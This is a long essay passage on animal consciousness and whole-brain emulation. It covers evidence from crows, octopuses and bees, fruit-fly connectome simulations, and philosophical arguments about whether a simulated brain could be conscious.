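Mallatt, a biologist, and Feinberg, a neurologist and psychiatrist, take a position between Putnam's and the modest identity theory. They think consciousness evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, so it has more than one physical basis. But they think only a few designs can produce it.

Shapiro's example of such a constraint is a drill for boring through rock. The bit has to be made of diamond or hardened metal, and only two types are used, although engineers could in theory choose from countless shapes and materials. Mallatt and Feinberg see similar limits on brains. An animal that finds its way by sight needs eyes that form an image, and an animal that learns from experience needs a lot of memory. Brains also tend to evolve in modules, because long nerve fibres use more energy.

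They illustrate how two designs can reach the same result with the nerve fibres that squid and fish use to escape. The speed V of a signal along a fibre follows

V ∝ (1/C) × √(d / (4 × R × r))

where d is the fibre's diameter, C and R are the capacitance and resistance of its membrane, and r is the resistance of the fluid inside. A squid's giant fibre can be 1 mm wide and a fish's only 0.04 mm, which is 25 times narrower. With everything else equal, the squid's signal would travel √25 = 5 times as fast. The fish compensates with myelin, a fatty sheath that changes the electrical properties of the membrane.

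Polger and Shapiro would probably reply that both fibres work the same way, with different values in one formula. Mallatt and Feinberg answer that when the values are far enough apart, the designs become different in kind. They make the same judgment about the forebrains of birds and mammals, which they think meet all four of Polger and Shapiro's conditions. On the third condition, though, they say only that the differences in wiring "could" be part of how the two brains produce the same mental abilities.

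Their argument for tight constraints is partly circular. They count an animal as conscious if it builds detailed maps of the world from several senses and can learn complex behaviour from reward and punishment. They find that all the animals that meet these criteria have mapped pathways, large memory regions and advanced senses. Some of this overlap was inevitable, because the criteria had already excluded animals without such features. With looser criteria, more than three groups would qualify, and they would have fewer features in common.

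Animals also share the constraints of having to grow a brain, feed it and carry it. If brains are modular because long fibres take a lot of resources, modularity may be common to conscious animals even if it has nothing to do with consciousness. A feature may therefore have evolved several times because it is useful for consciousness, or only because it takes few resources to build.

### Circular evidence

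The circularity in the octopus criteria affects the whole second step, because researchers usually use what an animal can do to decide whether it is conscious, whatever the species. Putnam noticed a similar problem in his own argument. We would not call an animal thirsty unless it tried to drink and stopped once it had drunk enough, so it is no surprise that all thirsty animals have a similar functional organisation.

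The philosopher Jonah Branding, in *Can a marker approach exclude?*, describes the problem as a catch-22. To develop a general theory of consciousness, we need to know which creatures are conscious, but to know that, we need a general theory. He compares this to someone who studies only bottle openers with a screw and concludes that every opener needs one. A guest then opens the wine with a pump that forces the cork out with air. Opening the bottle proves the theory wrong, but there is no equivalent test for consciousness in a snail.

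The neuroscientist Morten Overgaard similarly concludes in *Insect Consciousness* (2021) that cognitive tests can count as evidence that insects are conscious only if we already accept that different physical structures can produce the same mental state. Someone who thinks consciousness requires particular human brain structures can accept every test result and still deny that the insect feels anything. Even so, Overgaard thinks such tests may be the best way forward.

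This also means that the combined evidence from birds, octopuses and insects is weaker than it seems. Suppose that the case for each animal succeeds only if these functions indicate consciousness even in brains unlike ours, which all three cases assume, and the experiments on that animal really have demonstrated the functions. For illustration, the shared assumption might have a 60% chance of being true, and each set of experiments a 90% chance of having demonstrated the functions.

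1. The chance that any one case succeeds is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.
2. If the three cases were independent, the chance that all of them fail would be 0.46³, or about 0.10. At least one would then succeed with a probability of about 90%.
3. But if the common assumption is false, all three fail together. If it is true, they all fail only if all three sets of experiments are unsound, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001. The real chance that at least one succeeds is 0.6 × 0.999, or about 60%.

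Adding crabs, spiders and fish on the same basis could never raise the result above 60%, but a different kind of evidence could. Birds, for example, inherited much of the same brain as mammals, which is a reason to think they are conscious even if the common assumption is false. If that separate argument had an even chance of being right, the result would rise to 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 80%.

### Birch's cluster of abilities

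The most obvious source of evidence about the common assumption is people, who can report what they experience. Jonathan Birch, who led the British review of octopus sentience, explains in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2020) why it is hard to apply a human theory directly to animals. We have good evidence that a complete human global workspace is sufficient for consciousness, but no other animal has one. We cannot tell from the theory whether a workspace would still be sufficient without the ability to speak, or without the ability to think about other minds as well. Many more animals meet less demanding conditions, such as Merker's, but the evidence that these are sufficient is much weaker because it comes from people who cannot report their experiences.

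Birch suggests starting from a more modest hypothesis. Consciously perceiving something makes a group of mental abilities easier than perceiving it unconsciously does. He gives three candidates in addition to verbal report:

- Trace conditioning, the learning across a gap that flies can also do.
- Rapid reversal learning. In one experiment, arrowheads appeared before a target, and some participants saw them consciously while others did not. The arrows influenced everyone's responses. But when the researchers reversed the relation between the arrows and the target, only the people who saw the arrows adjusted within 100 trials.
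- Learning across the senses. Watching a speaker's lips can change the syllable a listener hears. In one study, this effect disappeared when the researchers kept the lips out of the viewer's awareness. A later study found that people could link sights and sounds unconsciously, though Birch suspects that some of them had heard the sounds.

Finding these abilities in a bee would not show that it is conscious, because it might use all of them unconsciously. Birch therefore proposes a second stage that uses masking. He means any procedure that stops a person from consciously perceiving a stimulus while the brain still processes it, such as a distraction or a second image that quickly follows the first. If masking removes all the abilities at once but leaves simpler learning intact, as it should in people, that would be evidence that the abilities belong together and that the mask has affected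 conscious perception.

Researchers have done a small part of this by distracting flies with puffs of air during trace conditioning. They could next test whether the same puffs also disrupt rapid reversal learning and learning across the senses, while leaving simple learning within one sense intact. If only trace conditioning suffered, the puffs would probably be interfering with memory across the gap between stimuli. Researchers could also compare species to see whether those that evolved one of the abilities tended to evolve the others.

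This would be much better evidence than a list of separate markers, but it might still have a simpler explanation. Distraction usually impairs difficult tasks more than easy ones, so several demanding abilities could fail together without any change in consciousness. To rule this out, the experiment would need an equally difficult control task that people can do unconsciously. The abilities might also fail together because they depend on one short-term memory store that the mask disrupts. Trace conditioning may not belong in the group, because there is evidence that people can sometimes learn this way without awareness.

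Birch compares the abilities to the symptoms of a disease, which are evidence of the disease but do not constitute it. He does not claim that the abilities are sufficient for consciousness. His method could therefore strengthen the first step of the argument by giving us much more reason to believe that bees are conscious. It would not establish that anything with these abilities is conscious, which the second step needs.

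### What consciousness might be for

The terms "integration", "selection" and "valuation" could describe many systems. A more specific account of what consciousness does might narrow them down. The philosophers Albert Newen and Carlos Montemayor offer one in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025), which distinguishes three forms of consciousness by their functions.

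Basic arousal is the oldest. It includes pain, hunger and other urgent feelings, and its purpose is to raise an alarm when the body is in danger. A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away before feeling pain, so pain is not needed to trigger the movement. But the pain continues, which keeps the hand away from the stove and makes the person rest it while it heals. Pain also teaches people to avoid other things that hurt, sometimes after a single experience.

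General alertness is the ability to focus on one thing among several. Ruhr University Bochum's *Why Do We Have a Consciousness?* (2025) gives the example of someone who notices smoke during a conversation and, by concentrating on it, can learn that it comes from fire. Reflexive self-consciousness is awareness of one's own mental states, and it helps with long-term planning and dealing with others. For example, monkeys that had to remember a picture could take a memory test for a large reward or skip it for a small one. They skipped it more often after a long delay, as if they knew that they had forgotten. Newen and Montemayor treat reflexive self-consciousness as general alertness directed at oneself, not as a further kind of experience.

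Newen and Montemayor separate basic arousal from alertness, partly on the basis of an experiment on anaesthetised macaques. Researchers electrically stimulated the animals' central thalamus, and they woke up and reacted to touch and pain. On Newen and Montemayor's account, the macaques were still not alert enough for tasks that need focused attention. They lost consciousness again when the stimulation stopped. This fits the idea that a basic form of consciousness can exist without focused attention. It is weaker evidence that this form can exist without a cortex, because the macaques still had one and the experimenters thought the thalamus worked by controlling it.

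Newen and Montemayor's account fits the animal evidence fairly well. Basic arousal is close to valuation, and an octopus that tends an injured arm or a bee that grooms a heated antenna is caring for its body much as the account predicts. General alertness is close to selection. Integration doesn't match any single form of consciousness in the account, perhaps because all three forms require some of it. Newen and Montemayor expect brain mechanisms to differ between species, but they also link general alertness to the cortex. To include crows, they would have to count the NCL as equivalent to the cortex.

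Even a correct account of what consciousness is for would not show what produces it, because different mechanisms can do the same job. Sweating and a fan can both cool the body, for example. Newen and Montemayor accept that a mechanism without consciousness could, in principle, trigger the same emergency response as pain. Anything with such a mechanism would be in pain if pain is simply whatever triggers that response, but it might feel nothing if pain is only one way of triggering it.

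## A computer model of a fly brain and the gap between living and simulated brains

The third step of the argument is that a computer would be conscious if it performed the right functions. The fruit fly is a good test case because there is some reason to think the living insect is conscious, and researchers have turned a map of its whole brain into a working computer program.

### The wiring map

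Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, 2024) mapped the brain of one adult female fly. The map contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, the contacts where one neuron signals to another. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons. Another team had already sliced the fly's brain and photographed it with an electron microscope. Software traced each neuron from image to image, and people then corrected its mistakes. The corrections took about 33 person-years, according to Mineault (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). Other programs located the synapses and predicted which chemical each neuron releases, which indicates whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it contacts.

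### How the model works

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used the map to build a model of 127,400 neurons. Every model neuron follows the same rule:

1. At rest, its voltage is −52 millivolts (mV).
2. When a connected neuron fires, the signal arrives 1.8 milliseconds later and changes the input by 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two. Excitatory neurons raise the input and inhibitory ones lower it.
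3. The input fades quickly. The voltage follows it more slowly and leaks back towards rest.
4. If the voltage reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

With v for the voltage, g for the input and time in milliseconds, the third point is

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Suppose one neuron excites another through 100 synapses. When the first neuron fires once, g jumps by 27.5 mV in the second. The second neuron's voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds later, but it has risen by only 4.3 mV, which is too little to make the neuron fire. If two such neurons fire together, the voltage rises by up to 8.7 mV. The second neuron needs a rise of only 7 mV, so it fires.

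The team took the model's electrical constants from earlier work on flies, except for the effect of a single synapse, which they set themselves. They did not train the model on any behaviour.

### How well it predicted living flies

The researchers first switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the real wiring.

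Shiu and colleagues then tested the model's predictions on living flies, using light to activate one type of neuron at a time. The model predicted that 11 of 106 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten of them did. Four of the other 95 did too. The model was therefore correct for 101 types, but predicting "no" for every type would have been correct for 92, because only 14 types made the fly extend its proboscis. Across all 164 predictions the team tested, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this experiment.

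The model's surprising prediction about one group of taste neurons is more impressive than these totals. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that they would inhibit feeding on weak sugar but would not prevent feeding on strong sugar, and living flies behaved this way.

The wiring evidently determines much of how a fly's brain responds to taste. The model is better at predicting which neurons respond than how strongly they respond, and the researchers did not expect it to predict exact firing rates.

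### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly brain to a virtual body (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). A video showed the virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain was essentially the 2024 model. The team hand-picked a few of its output neurons to control the fly's direction and speed, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The account describes the activity of the fly's simulated visual system as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affected what the fly did.

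*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that some neuroscientists accused the company of misleading conduct. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded with a parody. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes how the team connected the wiring of a nematode worm to a virtual fly body and trained the combination until the worm's network could control the body. A worm has no wiring for six legs, so the training must have supplied the ability to control them. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that a model has captured the brain that normally produces it.

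More virtual flies followed in September, after the release of a map of a male fly's nervous system. People posted videos of them playing games such as Doom. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code was available did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He also says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. That is very likely true of these demonstrations, but whether a better model could be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is right.

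### Untrained models in simulated bodies

Two studies from late 2026 are more informative because they left the brain untrained and tested what the wiring contributed. They used wiring maps that include the nerve cord, the fly's rough equivalent of a spinal cord. One of these maps, from a female, appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*.

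In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) placed a network of 172,433 neurons in a virtual body and let it walk around arenas containing a total of 32 odour sources. The virtual fly reached an average of 30.25 of them. When the researchers rewired the network at random, while keeping each neuron's number of connections the same, the fly reached only 5.8.

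However, a rule written by the researchers, not the network, worked out which way to turn by comparing the odour on the fly's left and right. The network supplied a number, the "valence", that scaled the turn. Valence is the balance between mushroom-body neurons that drive approach and those that drive avoidance. A positive valence turned the fly towards the odour and a negative one turned it away.

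In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt this system to find out how much the wiring mattered. The table gives the average number of odour sources the rebuilt fly reached.

| | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring | Main mushroom-body neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network supplies the valence | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Valence fixed at +1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

Once the valence was fixed, a simulated fly with scrambled wiring found food as well as one with the real wiring. With the turning rule switched off, the fly with the real wiring reached 1.9 sources, no better than a random walk. The rebuild showed the same pattern as the original, though it did not match the original score. Minnick and colleagues had written that their tests measured the valence and did not show that the network computed the turn.

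Muñoz Arias also ran the female and male maps in two virtual bodies that other researchers had built, one for walking and one for flight. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend, and pushing a leg joint made the leg resist. In the male, an approaching dark disc triggered the signal for take-off. But neither fly could stand or walk on six legs, and in free flight both tipped over within about a quarter of a second, so engineered controllers had to supply the coordination.

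### What the models leave out

Some of these failures have known causes, because a wiring map records only part of what a nervous system does.

- Many neurons release chemicals that change how other neurons behave, sometimes at a distance. The 2024 model predicted that a cell type called Usnea would not matter for feeding, but living flies need it. Blocking the production of one class of these chemicals in Usnea had the same effect as silencing it.
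- Some neurons pass current directly to each other through electrical synapses, which the maps do not include. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the jump muscle's motor neuron until Minnick and colleagues added such a link by hand.
- Real neurons are active even when nothing is happening. The standard model is silent until someone stimulates it, so its inhibitory neurons often have nothing to inhibit. Neurons that steer a walking fly by quietening the legs on one side therefore fail to do so.
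- The connections do not change with experience unless the researchers add a rule for changing them.
- Hunger, tiredness and mating all alter how a fly responds to the same smell. Eon Systems acknowledges that its fly largely lacks such internal states.

The models also treat every neuron as electrically identical, whatever its shape. Researchers can add many of these features, and several groups have started to, but each addition requires measurements that the map does not contain.

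### Accurate wiring and untested functions

The simulated fly has nearly the same wiring as the real one, but there is little evidence that it integrates information or values outcomes in the way a living fly does. By contrast, an octopus's behaviour suggests that it does both, even though its brain looks very different from ours.

The 2024 model does some simple integration. Bitter tastes suppress its response to sugar, and water increases it. But when Muñoz Arias switched on all the senses of the walking fly together, it mostly showed separate reflexes. The fly did not steer towards food by smell, and the signal from sugar under its feet never reached the neuron that extends the proboscis, although it would in a living fly.

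The evidence for valuation comes mainly from a learning experiment. Minnick and colleagues paired an odour with a punishment signal and let the relevant mushroom-body synapses weaken. The valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33. All 20 simulated flies reached the odour before training, and none did afterwards.

This resembles a fly learning that a smell is bad, except that the punishment signal came from the researchers rather than from anything the network had detected. With the wiring as mapped, punishment without the odour had almost as strong an effect. About two thirds of the model's Kenyon cells fired with or without an odour, whereas in a living fly only 5 to 10% respond to any one odour. The model learned about the odour itself only after the team reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15%. The experiment shows that a known learning rule can work on this wiring, but not that the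 network can judge for itself what is good or bad.

Neither study tested whether the simulated fly could weigh sugar against heat, as bees do, or learn across a gap of 20 seconds, as living flies do. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, argues that an emulation should not be judged by its outward behaviour alone, because thoughts, memories and feelings matter too. At present, even someone who accepts step three has little reason to think that a simulated fly is conscious. It is harder to say whether one would be conscious if it did everything a living fly's brain does.

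### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists would answer yes. *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, for example, argues that tormenting an emulated person would be wrong for the same reasons as tormenting a human, but acknowledges that this will not persuade anyone who rejects functionalism. The best-known argument for the functionalist answer is a thought experiment that the philosopher David Chalmers developed in detail. Suppose that surgeons gradually replace the brain of the retired teacher from the first section:

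1. They replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron would have. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so she behaves the same.
2. They repeat this until she has no neurons left. Throughout, she says that the red of her curtains looks as vivid as ever.
3. If she no longer has any experience at the end, it must have either vanished suddenly or faded. It would be strange if replacing a single neuron removed it all at once.
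4. If it faded, there was a time when she saw only a dull pink but sincerely insisted that it was bright red, although her reasoning was otherwise perfect. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that she could be so wrong about her own experience.
5. It is therefore more plausible that her experience never changed.

In another version, the surgeons install a switch that lets them alternate between using part of her brain and an equivalent chip. If the chip produced a different experience, they could make her curtains look red, then blue, then red again without her noticing.

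In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues that the first step is impossible because a chip made of different material will not do exactly what a neuron does. It may respond a millisecond late or fall slightly out of step with its neighbours. Over billions of replacements, these differences would add up and change both the teacher's behaviour and her experience.

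Chalmers replies that neurons are noisy. The same neuron might respond a millisecond earlier or later on different occasions, so a chip only has to stay within the range of what the neuron could have done. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change each time they are used, so small differences build up.

Chalmers has the stronger case, at least on timing. Fatigue and coffee also change how the teacher's neurons respond, and nobody thinks they might leave her without experience. The differences would block the argument only if they were of a kind that matters for consciousness, and Godfrey-Smith accepts that his point about timing does not show that they are.

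The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion, because the dispute is about whether the teacher's experience could change even if her behavior stayed the same. *Everything and More*, a paper on the prospects of brain emulation, explains why the two sides have different intuitions. A belief seems to be any state that functions as one, for example by guiding action and supporting inferences, but it is much less obvious that seeing green is only a matter of how a state functions.

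The thought experiment has two further limits here. First, it is persuasive because it would be odd for a rational person to be wrong about her own experience. A fly cannot say or believe anything about its experience, so there would be no such oddity if its experience faded as surgeons replaced its neurons. Second, the teacher ends up with a head full of separate chips that send signals to one another, which is physically very different from a program running on an ordinary computer. Someone could accept that she is still conscious and deny that the program would be.

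### Electrical rhythms across the brain

Godfrey-Smith thinks that many animals very different from us, perhaps including flies, have experiences, but that ordinary computers do not, whatever program they run. His reason is that neurons in a nervous system send signals to particular other neurons, while whole regions also produce slower, more diffuse electrical patterns, including the brain waves that doctors record from the scalp. In people, these patterns seem to have a role in attention, sleep and anaesthesia.

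He bases part of his case on fly experiments from Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory. In one published in 2020, flies saw a large and a small object flickering at different rates. They usually attended to the large one, and its flicker rate appeared in their brain activity. The researchers then activated a reward circuit to make the small object more attractive. The flies attended to it more often, and the brain rhythm that accompanies attention in flies synchronized with the small object's flicker.

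Godfrey-Smith also thinks these patterns resemble experience. At any moment, a person's experience combines what they are attending to with a background of bodily feeling, mood and energy. An electrical pattern that spreads across the brain and responds to every sense at once would naturally combine things in this way. The fly models have no such patterns, because their neurons affect one another only through individual synapses.

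The evidence is mostly correlational, however. The rhythms could be a by-product of the signals responsible for consciousness, much as the roar of a football crowd rises and falls with the game but doesn't move the ball. Block has also argued that electric lights constantly expose people to flicker that might disturb their brain rhythms, so the effects should be more obvious if the rhythms were central to consciousness. Godfrey-Smith called this a good question and left it open.

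A functionalist could also propose adding the rhythms to the simulation. Godfrey-Smith would reject this because the machine would then contain only a description of the electrical patterns, not the patterns themselves. But he thinks engineers might be able to build hardware that physically has these patterns, and that such a machine might not need to be alive.

### Consciousness as a feature of living bodies

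In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that being alive may be necessary for consciousness. He starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals. Many of these signals come from inside the body, and predicting them well helps the brain keep temperature, blood sugar and heartbeat within safe limits. On his account, emotions and moods are how this regulation feels to the animal. Even single cells need to regulate themselves, because they have to keep rebuilding themselves to stay alive. A computer has no such need, since its memory chips stay intact whether or not the program runs well.

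This fits the self-protective behaviour of octopuses and bees rather well. Seth adds that a neuron's activity changes the neuron itself, so a brain may have no program that can be separated from its hardware and copied, as a computer's software can.

Proponents of such views often point out that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Critics usually reply that a simulated calculator really does add. Whether a simulated brain would be conscious depends on whether consciousness is more like rain, which a computer can only represent, or more like addition, which it can perform, and neither example can settle that.

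Seth's argument is weakest where it infers what consciousness needs from how it evolved. Even if feelings evolved to keep bodies alive, it does not follow that only living bodies can have them. It is also unclear which part of being alive would matter. A patient under deep anaesthesia still digests food, repairs cells and regulates blood sugar, so these processes are not enough for consciousness, and nobody has shown that any of them is necessary.

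### What the hardware does

Integrated information theory gives the clearest reason to doubt that any program could be enough for consciousness. Suppose two neurons, A and B, excite each other. In a brain, a physical connection links them, and cutting it changes what both do. A computer stores their voltages as two numbers in memory, and the processor uses A's number to calculate a new one for B. It then uses the same circuits to update a neuron on the other side of the simulated brain, or to display an email.

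Only physical effects count towards Φ, and the transistors of an ordinary processor have the same connections whether they are simulating a fly or adding up a spreadsheet. Proponents expect the processor to count as many small units, each with a very low Φ. A more accurate simulation would not change this. But a chip with a separate physical component for each neuron, connected as in the fly, might have a high Φ and be conscious.

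This position is appealing because it makes consciousness a physical fact about the machine, which does not depend on how anyone interprets the numbers in its memory. Its drawback is that whether a system has experiences does not depend on what it does. An emulation of the teacher could describe her curtains exactly as she does and feel nothing, and no conversation with it would reveal this. Another objection came in 2014, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, even though it did nothing intelligent. Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Many researchers regard that as a good reason to reject the theory.

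### What the animal evidence can say

The four positions differ much more about computers than about animals:

| Position | A living fly | An accurate simulation of it on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious if its brain performs the right functions | Conscious on the same condition |
| Godfrey-Smith | May well be conscious, perhaps only to a slight degree | Not conscious without different hardware |
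| Seth | Could be conscious | Very unlikely to be conscious |
| Integrated information theory | Conscious if its brain has enough Φ | Not conscious as a whole |

Someone who holds any of these positions can accept that crows, octopuses and bees are conscious, so proving that bees feel pain would do little to settle which is right. The animals differ in anatomy, but all have living neurons, which moving a brain onto a computer would replace.

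The variety among animal brains can support opposite conclusions. Functionalists argue that because brains with very different layouts perform similar functions, the functions matter. Godfrey-Smith notes that these brains also share the basic biology of neurons, and concludes that the biology probably matters too.

A simulated fly runs on a computer instead of living cells, but today's models also leave out chemical modulation, internal states and most learning. If such a fly felt nothing, the cause could be the computer or any of these omissions. Researchers also have no way yet to tell whether a simulated fly feels anything, or even whether a living one does.

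## Which features of a human brain an emulation would need to keep

This section assumes that a simulation can be conscious, despite the objections about hardware and living tissue. The builder of the retired teacher's emulation still has to decide what to copy. Crows manage without a neocortex, but that doesn't show that the emulation could, because a human brain may depend on parts that other conscious brains do without.

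### Needed for any consciousness or needed in a human

The claim that consciousness needs a neocortex could mean that no creature can be conscious without one. Crows have no neocortex, so a single conscious crow would refute this. The claim could also mean that a human brain would stop being conscious if it lost its neocortex, which could be true even if crows are conscious.

Bees, for example, get oxygen without lungs, through a network of tubes that carries air to their tissues. Removing a person's lungs would still be fatal, because human blood picks up its oxygen there.

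The teacher's brain depends on its neocortex in a similar way. Her thalamus sends most of its signals there and receives even more back. If the builder deleted the neocortex, these signals would have nowhere to go. A crow's thalamus sends its signals to the pallium instead. *Dopamine modulation of learning and memory in the prefrontal cortex* (2014) raises the possibility that what evolved into layers in mammals evolved into separate regions in birds. If so, the crow's brain carries out the layers' functions in those regions, and an emulation of the teacher's brain without the layers would lose steps that the crow has kept.

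Cases of children with hydranencephaly do not support deleting the cortex from an emulation either, because these children's brains developed without most of the cortex. The teacher's brain has relied on its cortex for decades, and an emulation would start from the brain as it is organized in adulthood.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that consciousness might depend on bodily regulation and on action in an environment. If so, an emulation would also need a simulated body and surroundings, with the right timing between them and the brain.

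### An unlayered prefrontal cortex

Replacing a part of the brain is more promising than deleting it. Suppose the builder copies most of the teacher's brain neuron by neuron, but replaces the layered circuits of her prefrontal cortex with an unlayered network like the crow's NCL.

The NCL is a good model because much of its activity resembles that of the monkey prefrontal cortex. *“Prefrontal” Neuronal Foundations of Visual Asymmetries in Pigeons* lists similarities in working memory, judging value, following abstract rules and representing number, among other tasks.

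One recent experiment shows how an unlayered brain area handles attention. Hahn, Fongaro and Rose (2025), in *Neuronal correlates of endogenous selective attention in the endbrain of crows*, presented two crows with three coloured squares. After a delay the squares reappeared, and the crow had to report whether one had changed colour. On some trials, an earlier cue indicated which square to watch.

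The team recorded from 356 NCL neurons. About half carried information about the cue's location, and about a quarter about colour. The neurons distinguished the colours at a location when the crow was attending to it, but hardly at all when the cue had pointed elsewhere. The unlayered NCL therefore mainly represented the relevant colour.

Now suppose the teacher's emulation does the same task. Its new prefrontal network has to do the following:

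1. It receives the cue from the visual areas and registers that the middle square matters.
2. It sends signals back to the visual areas that favour the middle square.
3. It keeps the colour available after the squares disappear.
4. It compares the remembered colour with the new one and passes the result to the areas that control speech, so that she says "it changed".

If the network skipped the second step, she might still answer correctly. But her visual areas would lose the feedback they used to get, and the rest of her brain might have less access to what she saw. On global workspace theory, that could change what she was conscious of, so the builder has to check the network's exchanges with the rest of the brain as well as her answers.

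The crow's brain hints at how to make these connections without layers. *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale* confirms that the NCL receives information from several senses. The NCL sends signals to the arcopallium, and some arcopallial neurons send signals back to the NCL on both sides of the brain. Some of the fibres that deliver dopamine in mammals end in particular layers of the prefrontal cortex, while some of those in birds wrap around individual neurons like baskets. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* suggests that the baskets might do a similar job to the layered endings. If that is right, the replacement network could direct dopamine to chosen cells without layers.

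### Three versions of the replacement

The builder could make the replacement match the original to different degrees:

| Version | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Neurons and wiring | Every neuron and connection, including the layers | Only the material |
| (b) Activity and connections | The information the circuit holds from moment to moment, and its exchanges with the rest of the brain | Layers, cell types and individual connections |
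| (c) Input and output | The signals that leave the circuit, given those that have entered | Everything inside |

The bird evidence best supports version (b). If crows are conscious and their NCL contributes to their experience, then an unlayered network can contribute to conscious experience. Version (a) would therefore copy more than consciousness in general requires, although it would be the safest choice for the teacher.

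The two crows in Hahn and colleagues' experiment suggest that even version (b) may not require an emulation to match every rise and fall in activity. In one bird, information about the cue was strong while the colours were on the screen and again during the comparison, but weak during the delay. In the other, it lasted throughout the trial. The electrodes may have sampled different kinds of neuron, but both birds did the task very well.

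The support for version (b) has limits. Each crow's NCL developed together with the rest of its brain, and nobody has connected such a network to a human one. The recordings show similar kinds of activity in crows and monkeys, but they don't show that one circuit could take over the other's signals. They also show nothing about speech or planning a year ahead. They would not justify removing the layers from the teacher's visual cortex, because birds have layer-like circuits in their sensory areas.

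Birds provide no evidence for version (c), because every bird brain has rich internal activity. The philosopher Michael Pelczar defends something close to this version in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, using a thought experiment in which a giant spreadsheet replaces someone's visual cortex. For each pattern of incoming signals, the spreadsheet lists the pattern to send out and the sheet to use next, so the rest of the brain receives exactly what it would have received before. Pelczar adapts Chalmers's switch example to argue that the person's experience would stay the same.

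This is a much stronger claim than Chalmers's, because his chips keep the original pattern of interactions, whereas the spreadsheet looks up an answer. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, two systems with the same behaviour and self-reports could have different experiences if their internal structures differ in a relevant way. Pelczar also points out that similarities between intelligent animals cannot settle whether internal structure matters, because their brains have similar inputs and outputs as well as similar wiring.

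Nobody could build the spreadsheet. A circuit with only 300 incoming fibres, each either on or off, has 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) possible input patterns at a single moment, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real version (c) would need a more compact method, perhaps an artificial neural network, and its internal activity might or might not resemble the original circuit's.

Version (b) may be hard to build without first building version (a). *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) proposes models that learn to predict an animal's neural activity and behaviour from recordings, which would avoid copying the wiring. But Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reported in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that no method had yet captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, and that recordings from people covered only tiny regions. So the builder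 would probably need a detailed map of the teacher's prefrontal cortex to find out what the replacement has to do.

### Being conscious and being the same person

Even if the unlayered network kept the emulation conscious, it might not preserve the teacher. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex usually remain conscious but can become impulsive or lose the ability to plan. A network with a crow's general abilities could hold a colour in memory without having the teacher's patience, sense of humour or habit of checking the back row first.

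The builder has to keep four things apart:

- Consciousness requires that the emulation experience something.
- Sameness of experience requires that red look to it as red looked to her.
- Memory requires what she learned, such as her pupils' names.
- Personality requires her usual ways of choosing and reacting.

An emulation could be conscious without having the original person's memories or personality. The details of the wiring matter more for memory and personality than for consciousness in general, because much of what a person learns seems to be stored in the strengths of particular connections. The builder might be able to store the same information in a different network, but would have to read it out of the original connections before discarding them.

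Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. A true emulation would either recall the event or report having no memory of it.

A perfect match would not settle whether the emulation is the teacher or a new person who resembles her. If two computers ran the same emulation, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* would count two conscious processes, just as two people with similar brains are still two people. The emulation's own opinion would not help much. One respondent to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, noted that a faithful emulation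 of an enthusiast for uploading would remain enthusiastic by definition.

### Choosing the level of detail by testing

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes choosing an emulation's level of detail by comparing its performance with the original person's. Linssen and Koene, who both work at Carboncopies, set aside the debates about consciousness and identity and assume that emulation will succeed.

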